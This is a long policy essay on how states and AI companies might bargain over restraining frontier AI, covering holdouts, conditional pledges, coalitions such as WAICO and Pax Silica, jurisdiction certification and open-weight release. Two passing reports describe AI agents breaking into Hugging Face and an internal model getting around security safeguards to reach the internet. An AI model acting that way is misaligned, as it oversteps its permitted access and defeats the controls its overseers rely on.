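The nine can protect themselves from hold-up by making their restraint conditional on the leading power's signature. They then spend nothing until it signs, and the price stays at 34 instead of rising to 43, though it doesn't fall to 5.

Conditions help more when there are two leading powers, because much of what each hopes to gain from racing is protection against the other. Suppose a power values its chance of a lead at 12, and 8 of that is fear of losing to its rival. If it signs on condition that the rival signs too, and each can check the other, that fear largely goes away and joining leaves it 3 better off. Neither power then needs payment to join, though either could still ask for it.

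The condition should name only the powers whose refusal would ruin the agreement. If it names all ten states, any of the other nine can hold out in the same way.

A deadline to prevent stalling is hard to make credible. The nine would still gain 63 from a signature the day after it passed, so the leading power expects them to keep talking. Delay may also favor the leading power. In a standard bargaining model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and the one that loses less from delay gets more. Suppose each month of delay reduces what the nine stand to gain by 10%, and what the leading power stands to gain by only 2%. The leading power then gets about 83% of the net gain, the payment rises to 53, and each of the nine is left with about 1.

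A coalition that is hurrying because of danger is in this position unless the leading power sees the same danger. The nine could make a deadline credible by putting the money in a fund that automatically returns it to them on a set date. A new offer would then need a new vote in each of the nine parliaments. If the leading power believed that this was the last offer, slightly more than 5 would be enough.

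The coalition can also set payments in advance, based on something it can measure. It might pay a published rate for each advanced chip that a state places under supervision, whoever owns it. The leading power can then accept or refuse the rate, but gains nothing by stressing how much the others need its participation. The rate should cover only chips that a state owned before the announcement, or states will buy chips to collect the payment. If the rate is too low, the leading power stays out, as in the example with the offer of 5.

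When a holdout demands privileges, a promise of equal treatment works better than a list of what the coalition would want in return for each one. If the coalition has promised every member any concession it gives to one, it can't loosen a limit for the leading power without loosening it for everyone. It can credibly refuse, because agreeing would leave it with a bargain not worth having.

### When a state can buy elsewhere

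Sanctions researchers call a government that supplies the target of someone else's sanctions a *black knight*. In a well-known case, the United States and Britain offered to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam, then withdrew the offer in 1956 as relations with Egypt worsened. The Soviet Union paid for much of the dam instead.

For the middle power with chips in the earlier example, joining the bargain was worth 4.5 more than refusing. It will refuse if a rival supplier asks for no restraint and offers it AI worth more than 4.5 on top of what leaks from the coalition anyway. The rival's AI can be worth much less than the coalition's, which is worth 10. If the rival also shields the state from the coalition's penalties, so that the expected penalty falls from 3 to 1, AI worth more than 2.5 is enough.

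Competition between suppliers also limits what either can ask for. Suppose a coalition offers a state verified AI worth 10, and a rival offers AI worth 8 with no conditions. Leaving aside penalties and the state's own effect on safety, the coalition can ask the state to give up at most 2 in value through restraint. If it asks for more, the state will choose the rival. If the verified AI were worth only 7, the coalition would have to pay the state 1 before it could ask for any restraint. To ask for more, the coalition has to offer better AI or get the rival to set conditions too.

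China's open models make this harder, because even if the Chinese government wanted restraint in return for them, it could not enforce the condition. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, gave the United Nations (UN) Security Council a small example in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt. The team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model.

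Rival suppliers can agree on minimum conditions without becoming allies. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies and the two main suppliers of nuclear technology, but after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they met with five other exporters in London and agreed on common rules for their sales, so that a buyer couldn't escape safeguards by changing suppliers. These meetings began the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's 2008 exemption for India shows that suppliers may waive such rules when an important buyer presses them. Still, the rules held for many countries over several decades. For AI, the equivalent would be an American and Chinese promise not to supply the most capable systems, or the chips to build them, to any state that refuses inspections.

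### The coalitions of 2026

In late 2026 states could choose among several AI groupings, none of which asked its members for restraint in the sense of the bargain.

On July 16, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy joined, and that China presented WAICO to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it.

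WAICO's members have a reason to distrust such a bargain. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A coalition that keeps its best systems for states that accept its limits would be using safety measures to deny technology to other states, whatever its motives.

The second grouping consists of the signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on September 21. Finland and Norway led the call. The list at its launch has 22 signatures but covers 20 countries, since two signatures are Finnish and one belongs to the president of the European Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, counts 22 countries. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South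 Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though the text remains open to other leaders.

The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy their models, independent evaluators with enough access to do the job, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". That institution could one day administer limits. For now, signing requires almost nothing of a government and gives it nothing that outsiders lack. Both *C* and *E* in the earlier inequality are close to zero, which helps explain how so many different governments could agree in one week.

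France, which had not signed at the launch, hosted a follow-up in November. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. A shared way of measuring models would help any later coalition, because members can't enforce a limit that each measures differently.

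The United States has built its groupings around supply chains. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, brings together countries that make chips, chipmaking equipment and the materials for both. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. Pax Silica is closer to an exclusive club than the September text is, because its members control goods that others need. But its purpose is to secure supply, and it doesn't limit what members build. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus for both Washington and Beijing as they look for AI partners. A government there can expect offers from both sides. Singapore has signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the September text.

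### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States and China, the two governments whose refusal would matter most, have also begun to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19 they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though Bessent described the agreement slightly more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

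The two agreements don't limit what either country may build. They cover things each side wants anyway, since neither gains from a misunderstood accident or a war that a machine starts.

Trump has consistently opposed limits on AI. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi sounds more willing to accept limits, but he risks little by saying so, because China is behind and would lose less if both sides stopped.

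The United States holds out because it wants to keep its lead in AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for this reason. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chip controls are the obvious tool. Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in September, which suggests that the controls hurt China.

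These positions may leave no room for a deal. Suppose the United States will accept limits only if they preserve a lead of at least 12 months, while China will accept them only if it is no more than six months behind. No limit would satisfy both. Waiting for a larger lead could make a deal harder to reach, because a government that is further ahead has less reason to stop, as in Stafford and Trager's model. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal.

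Even if China would not accept second place permanently, it might accept it for a few years if the agreement set a date by which both countries would be under the same limit. The United States would keep its lead while the two countries built up ways to check each other, and would then give it up. The weak point is the final date, when an American government would have to give up an advantage it still held. A neutral body could hold the chips China is due to receive, so that the transfer wouldn't depend on an American decision then.

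Chips are a dangerous thing for the United States to offer in exchange for restraint, though, because they would bring China closer to the danger threshold. They would have to stay in supervised data centres so that China could not use them to break the agreement.

In practice Washington has moved the other way. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to threaten it with and less to offer, which is one reason to seek a deal early.

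### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Another plan would start without China and put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. Amodei outlined it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as an "entente" strategy. Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to their adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same terms.

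Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* turns the idea into a programme. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to keep both from adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI risks and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. They would also spread AI's economic benefits faster within the coalition, for instance by harmonising drug approvals. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, but each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit less similar countries that met its standards, and ideally include the whole world in the end.

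Like the bargain, it offers benefits to members and denies them to outsiders, and it gets more attractive as it grows. But its members would go on building general AI, while accepting outside testing of their most powerful models and a government's right to block an unsafe one. In the inequality, a member bears a small *C* and keeps its share of any lead. That makes it much easier to join than the bargain, and probably easier to hold together, but it doesn't produce stabilization. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter rules, and his September 2026 plan adds a slower pace and, later, an agreement with authoritarian governments.

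The main difficulty is that the coalition's approach gives China a strong reason to develop AI faster. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and the coalition means to keep China in that position. China could escape it only by meeting the coalition's political standards as well as its technical ones, and its rulers would probably see a ban on AI-powered repression as a threat to their hold on power. China would therefore face the same denial whether or not it limited its AI, so the denial gives it no reason to accept limits.

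Amodei argues that the coalition helps even if some states never join, because it puts democracies in the best position to contain them. That is a reasonable case for a coalition that aims to win, but a weaker one for a coalition that needs everyone to stop, since China could cause a catastrophe without winning. The coalition could partly fix this by offering full membership to states that meet all its standards and a smaller package, perhaps including supervised computing power, to any state that accepts only the limits on AI.

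The bargain also has to compete with offers from other suppliers. Brazil, a democracy, helped found the Shanghai organisation. Many governments would rather deal with both sides than choose, and the June 2026 cutoff gave even close allies a reason to keep a second supplier.

### Who should start

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues begins with the United States and China. Either could ruin the bargain on its own, and two parties can negotiate faster than 20. If they agreed, nobody else could play them off against each other, and most other states would have little to gain by refusing.

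This route needs the two governments with the most to give up to move first, and one of them has said repeatedly that it doesn't want to. Waiting for them may take until after the danger threshold has been crossed. Defenders of the route can reply that hostile powers have done this before. The better precedent is the missile limits of 1972, which restrained the United States and the Soviet Union themselves but came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries had put forward identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, five years after the crisis, but that treaty mostly restrained other countries. An AI accident might shorten the wait, and the two governments can at least begin with the incident channel.

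In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori and co-authors propose a coalition that starts with middle powers, which would use their combined economic weight to make refusal costly until the superpowers joined too. They argue that middle powers have little hope of winning a race and would suffer from its outcome, whoever won.

They do have some leverage. The Netherlands, which signed the September text, is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. American AI companies also want European, Canadian and Gulf customers. Aguirre urged every country to close its market to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, and a group of countries that did so together would be harder to ignore than one.

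The obvious objection is that restraint by states that weren't going to build dangerous AI achieves nothing unless the superpowers follow, and the superpowers have little reason to follow. In the earlier example, a leading power that thought its refusal added two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would join only if the penalty for refusing rose from 3 to 19.6. Closing a few markets would hardly raise it that much. The superpowers could also retaliate with tariffs or by cutting off AI that the middle powers depend on.

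Disarmament treaties partly support this. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which took effect in 2021. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did better, with more than 160 members, but Russia never joined. Finland, Estonia and Latvia decided after Russia invaded Ukraine that they could no longer do without mines, and their withdrawals took effect around the turn of 2026. All three have since signed the September text on AI. They are likely to leave an AI agreement too if a neighbour outside it frightens them enough.

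Supporters of the middle-power route can answer that it doesn't have to succeed alone. If the leading power came to think its refusal added ten points to the risk, the required penalty would fall from 19.6 to 11.6. Persuasion therefore reduces the pressure needed, and a coalition can help persuade by sharing its test results and incident reports. Most middle powers also give up little by joining. If an accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, the standards, inspectors and institution would already be in place.

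The two routes are compatible. Middle powers could sign a treaty now that contains two kinds of duty. Testing, incident reports and stronger defences would apply at once, because they are worth having whatever the superpowers do. Limits on building general AI would apply only after the United States and China had both accepted them. The middle powers would then have given up little that a pivotal holdout could exploit, and neither superpower would be bound before the other. The middle powers would still need to agree beforehand on what they were willing to offer, because Washington and Beijing would each know that the limits couldn't take effect without its signature.

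## Firms that refuse or make restraint conditional

Governments would have to sign any bargain, but private companies build most of the systems it would limit. No government has yet imposed such limits, so the companies have had to decide for themselves whether to hold back.

### How a firm differs from a state

A government can order a firm to stop, and the firm usually has to obey. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models on the day it received such an order. Officials then made OpenAI postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit access at first (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A firm can therefore remain a holdout only if its government allows it or if it gets out of that government's reach.

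A firm also bears little of the cost of a catastrophe, since its shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Take a company worth $1 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth in June 2026 according to Dawn (2026). Suppose that skipping a $30 billion precaution adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. On average, the precaution saves the world $100 billion but saves the company only $10 billion, so the company has a financial reason to skip it.

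Lawsuits don't solve this, because a court can't collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

A firm that slows down alone loses market share almost at once, because its customers can switch to another model the same day, while a state that pauses may lose a strategic race years later. If a company is a month ahead of its nearest rival and it alone delays its next model by six weeks, it ends up two weeks behind, but it keeps its lead if every company delays by the same amount.

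Competition for recruits puts some pressure on firms to adopt responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. This tactic probably works well for practices that companies would rather adopt than lose good researchers, but it gives them only a weak reason to give up building general AI. Amodei also concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

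### How one refusal spreads

Suppose five companies lead the field. Company A refuses to hold back. B will hold back only if every rival does, while C tolerates one rival that races, D tolerates two and E tolerates three. A's refusal makes B race. Two companies are now racing, which is more than C will tolerate, so C joins them, followed by D and then E. If B had tolerated a single racing rival, A would have raced alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chain reactions like this in 1978 and showed that two groups with almost identical attitudes can behave in opposite ways.

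A company's tolerance for a refuser runs out for two reasons. The refuser takes customers and staff from companies that hold back, which raises those companies' *C*. It may also build the dangerous system anyway, in which case their restraint prevents less harm and their *r* falls.

Companies losing ground to a firm that refuses the bargain can ask their government either to restrain that firm or to release them from restraint. If the firm is abroad, the government can only release them. Officials who hear from their largest companies that the bargain will ruin them are likely to see more harm in joining, so one foreign firm's refusal can help keep a state out.

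Such lobbying can succeed even against mild rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit models for voluntary government review. The final version cut the time allowed for review from 90 days to 30, a change Politico called the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

### Meta and the European code

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever the company is based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign to help show that they complied with the Act. Meta refused to sign eight days later. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the leading Chinese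 developers did not sign.

After Meta refused to sign, Anthropic and Google still announced that they would, although Google complained that the rules could slow AI in Europe. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed too.

The likely reason is that the Act bound Meta whether or not it signed. The Commission could fine Meta up to 3% of its worldwide revenue once the Commission's enforcement powers began, which was due in August 2026. By not signing, Meta gave up an easy way to show compliance, but it still had the same legal duties as its rivals.

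### From a pledge to a condition

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. No law enforced this pledge, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Dawn reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a potentially dangerous model if rivals were close to matching it.

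Anthropic needed nobody's permission to change the policy and revised it three more times by the end of May. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025, which let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause at a danger threshold (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Anthropic gave competition as a reason, as the five-company example would predict, but rivals are a convenient excuse, and the timing doesn't prove that the companies were reacting to one another. The pledges still had some use. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for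 laws in California, New York and the European Union.

On June 4 Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would mainly change which company was in front.

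This statement did not commit Anthropic to anything until its rivals acted. Dawn reported that OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell reporters whether they would join. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and their signatures did not bind their employers. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs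 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Musk, who had backed a call for a six-month pause in 2023, did not sign.

On September 3, the sponsors of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on AI laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

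### The September promises

On September 12 the heads of four rival laboratories agreed in public that AI development should slow down. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning. By evening Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Meta was not among the four. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the plan, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*).

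Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would follow (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Amodei's plan for common limits on the speed of progress required the companies to coordinate, and he warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

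David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is evidence that an accident can slow a company down, but it doesn't show that a company will slow down because a rival promises to do the same.

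On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text describes four levels of checks on the companies, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers did not sign.

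Meta had refused the European code, and Nvidia's head had opposed Amodei's plan, yet both companies signed the accord. Signing committed them to little, since the accord did not require anyone to slow down. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

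### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic made larger sacrifices on November 30. It postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to at least January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

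The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

If a company trains such a model every 120 days and each wait delays the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait would slow the company by about 10%, and waits of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33% to 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

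None of this binds Anthropic, which describes the steps as experiments, and no other company took part. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement, the process Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow. In early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would match the delay.

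Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors don't always punish restraint. But they may have thought a six-week delay would cost little, or that it would help Anthropic avoid stricter rules. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors might still react very differently to a company that gave up general AI for years.

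### When conditional promises work

A promise to slow down if others do makes sense in an *assurance game*, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose four leading companies each get a payoff of 10 if all of them pause. A company that pauses while any rival races gets 2. A company that races gets 8 if all the others pause, and 6 otherwise.

Each company then does better by pausing if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that all three rivals will pause. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 87% sure that each one will pause. With nine rivals it would have to be about 96% sure of each, so a conditional promise gets harder to trigger as more companies reach the frontier.

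Inspections can provide this confidence even if they miss many violations. Suppose all three rivals say they have paused, and the company thinks each is 80% likely to be telling the truth. The chance that all three are telling the truth is only 51%, so the company races. Now suppose inspectors who catch 80% of cheats visit all three rivals and find nothing. The chance that all three are honest rises to 86%, and the company pauses. Inspectors who caught only 43% of cheats would still give the company enough confidence to pause.

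These results depend on racing alone being worth less than a joint pause. If it were worth 12 instead of 8, a company would race even if it were certain that its rivals had paused. Anthropic acknowledged this temptation in June when it wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". In that case, inspections would have to be fast as well as accurate. If rivals noticed within days and started racing again, a company that cheated would gain only a few days' lead, which is probably worth much less than 12.

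The conditions must also be compatible. Suppose one company will pause only for a fixed six months, and another only if the pause lasts until researchers show that the next models are safe. Unless the researchers show this in exactly six months, no pause satisfies both companies. Other conditions are compatible but hard to meet together. If one company insists on an American law and another on Chinese participation, neither will pause until both governments act. Amodei would let democracies slow down before China agrees, but only by as much as they are ahead, whereas Anthropic's June condition called for laboratories in multiple countries to stop.

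Identical conditions can fail too, if every company waits for another to stop first. The companies could avoid this by setting a common date to stop, provided that inspectors have first confirmed they can check each company.

If the companies insist on unanimity, any one of them can block the rest. Anthropic's condition covers developers "at or near the frontier", so any developer that gets close enough gains a veto, including one that wants to keep its rivals negotiating while it catches up. The companies could instead promise to pause as long as everyone outside the agreement is at least six months behind. In the five-company example, this could keep B from racing when A refuses, if A is far enough behind. The promise would expire once A came within six months, so it would give governments time to deal with A, but they would still have to do so.

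The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted could do some of the checking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company.

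This is a strong argument against relying on evaluators to enforce a pause. They have less to do in an assurance game, where they only need to report truthfully whether a forbidden training run is under way. If a company threw them out, its rivals would take that as a warning. But if the company had won the evaluators over, their reports would be worse than none, because rivals would rely on them when deciding to pause.

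### Reaching firms through their governments

A coalition has no authority over a company in a state that has refused the bargain, but its members can refuse to trade with that company. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and 11 co-authors, proposes a way to organise this. An international body would set minimum standards for AI and certify *jurisdictions*, meaning states, instead of individual companies. A state would be certified if it had written the standards into its own law and enforced them. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states or were made with it. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified states.

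A company's access to foreign markets would then depend on how well its government regulated it and its competitors. Civil aviation already works partly this way. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating after finding that its government was not overseeing airlines to international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe an individual airline was. Mexico changed its law, and the United States restored the rating in September 2023.

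Certification could also change which side companies lobby for. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100, and restraint would cost it 25. If its government stays uncertified, the company avoids that cost but loses the profit it makes in certified countries. It therefore lobbies against certification if those countries provide less than 25 of its profit, and for it if they provide more. As the coalition grows, some companies that opposed it can become supporters. But if an American company earns most of its money at home, a coalition without the United States might never provide enough of its profit to change its position.

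A practical advantage of certifying states rather than companies is that a government can search offices, demand records and fine companies within its borders, which an international body usually can't do. It can also protect the companies' trade secrets in the process. The drawback is that a careful company loses its markets if its state is uncertified, and a careless company in a certified state keeps its markets until its own government catches it.

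The import ban would be hard to apply broadly, because engineers almost everywhere now use AI to write software and design products. A customs officer can't tell which model engineers used to design a car. Members could more easily ban AI services and cloud contracts from uncertified states, since these have an identifiable seller.

Trager and his co-authors limited their plan to civilian AI because states are unlikely to let outsiders oversee their military systems. This leaves a serious gap in the bargain, since a company could keep its certified markets while building unrestricted general AI under a defence contract. Restraint would have to cover military projects as well, which would require the consent of the governments least willing to accept inspection.

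### Moving abroad

A company whose home state joins the bargain can try to move to a country that hasn't joined. It can register there within weeks, but moving what it needs to train a frontier model is much harder. New data centres take a long time to build, chips may need export licences, and many employees won't want to move.

Certification makes leaving less attractive. In the example above, suppose the company's home state has been certified and moving to an uncertified haven would cost the company 10. Moving saves it the 25 that restraint would cost but loses it the profit it makes in certified countries, so it gains only if that profit is less than 15 of its total 100. Those countries now include its old home, so few established companies would gain. A new company with rich backers and no customers has much less to lose, and a company that expects a decisive lead may not care about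 lost sales.

A firm's former home government may also keep some control after the firm moves. The company behind Manus, an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy the company that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls. A coalition could likewise require companies to get a licence before moving model weights or key technology out of a member state.

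A company can avoid a foreign regulator without relocating by serving customers over the internet. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. This shows that members can make a foreign service harder to find and pay for. But anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open models and run them without using its service.

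### Releasing the weights

Open-weight release weakens certification because there is no longer a seller to exclude. A member state can fine a company that uses a forbidden model, but it can't easily detect a small group running one on its own machines. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights gives the capability to every holdout, whereas a company that moves abroad takes it to only one haven.

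A company that is behind can attract users and outside developers by giving its model away, and it loses little revenue if few customers were paying for it. Some companies also defend openness on principle. Mistral told Axios that it is also risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power. A coalition that supplied only its own verified systems would face the same objection.

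The bargain could itself cause releases, because a company that expects a limit next year might publish its best model this year, to defeat the limit or to gain users while it can. Even if the company then complied fully, the model would remain in circulation. A coalition therefore has to restrict the release of the most capable models before its limit on training takes effect, perhaps from the day negotiations begin. It could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that if a state let its companies publish dangerous weights, all of its companies would lose market access.

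Even that would work only for companies with something to lose. A developer in an uncertified state with no foreign customers could publish its model anyway, and the coalition would have to rely on keeping the developer from getting chips and stolen weights.
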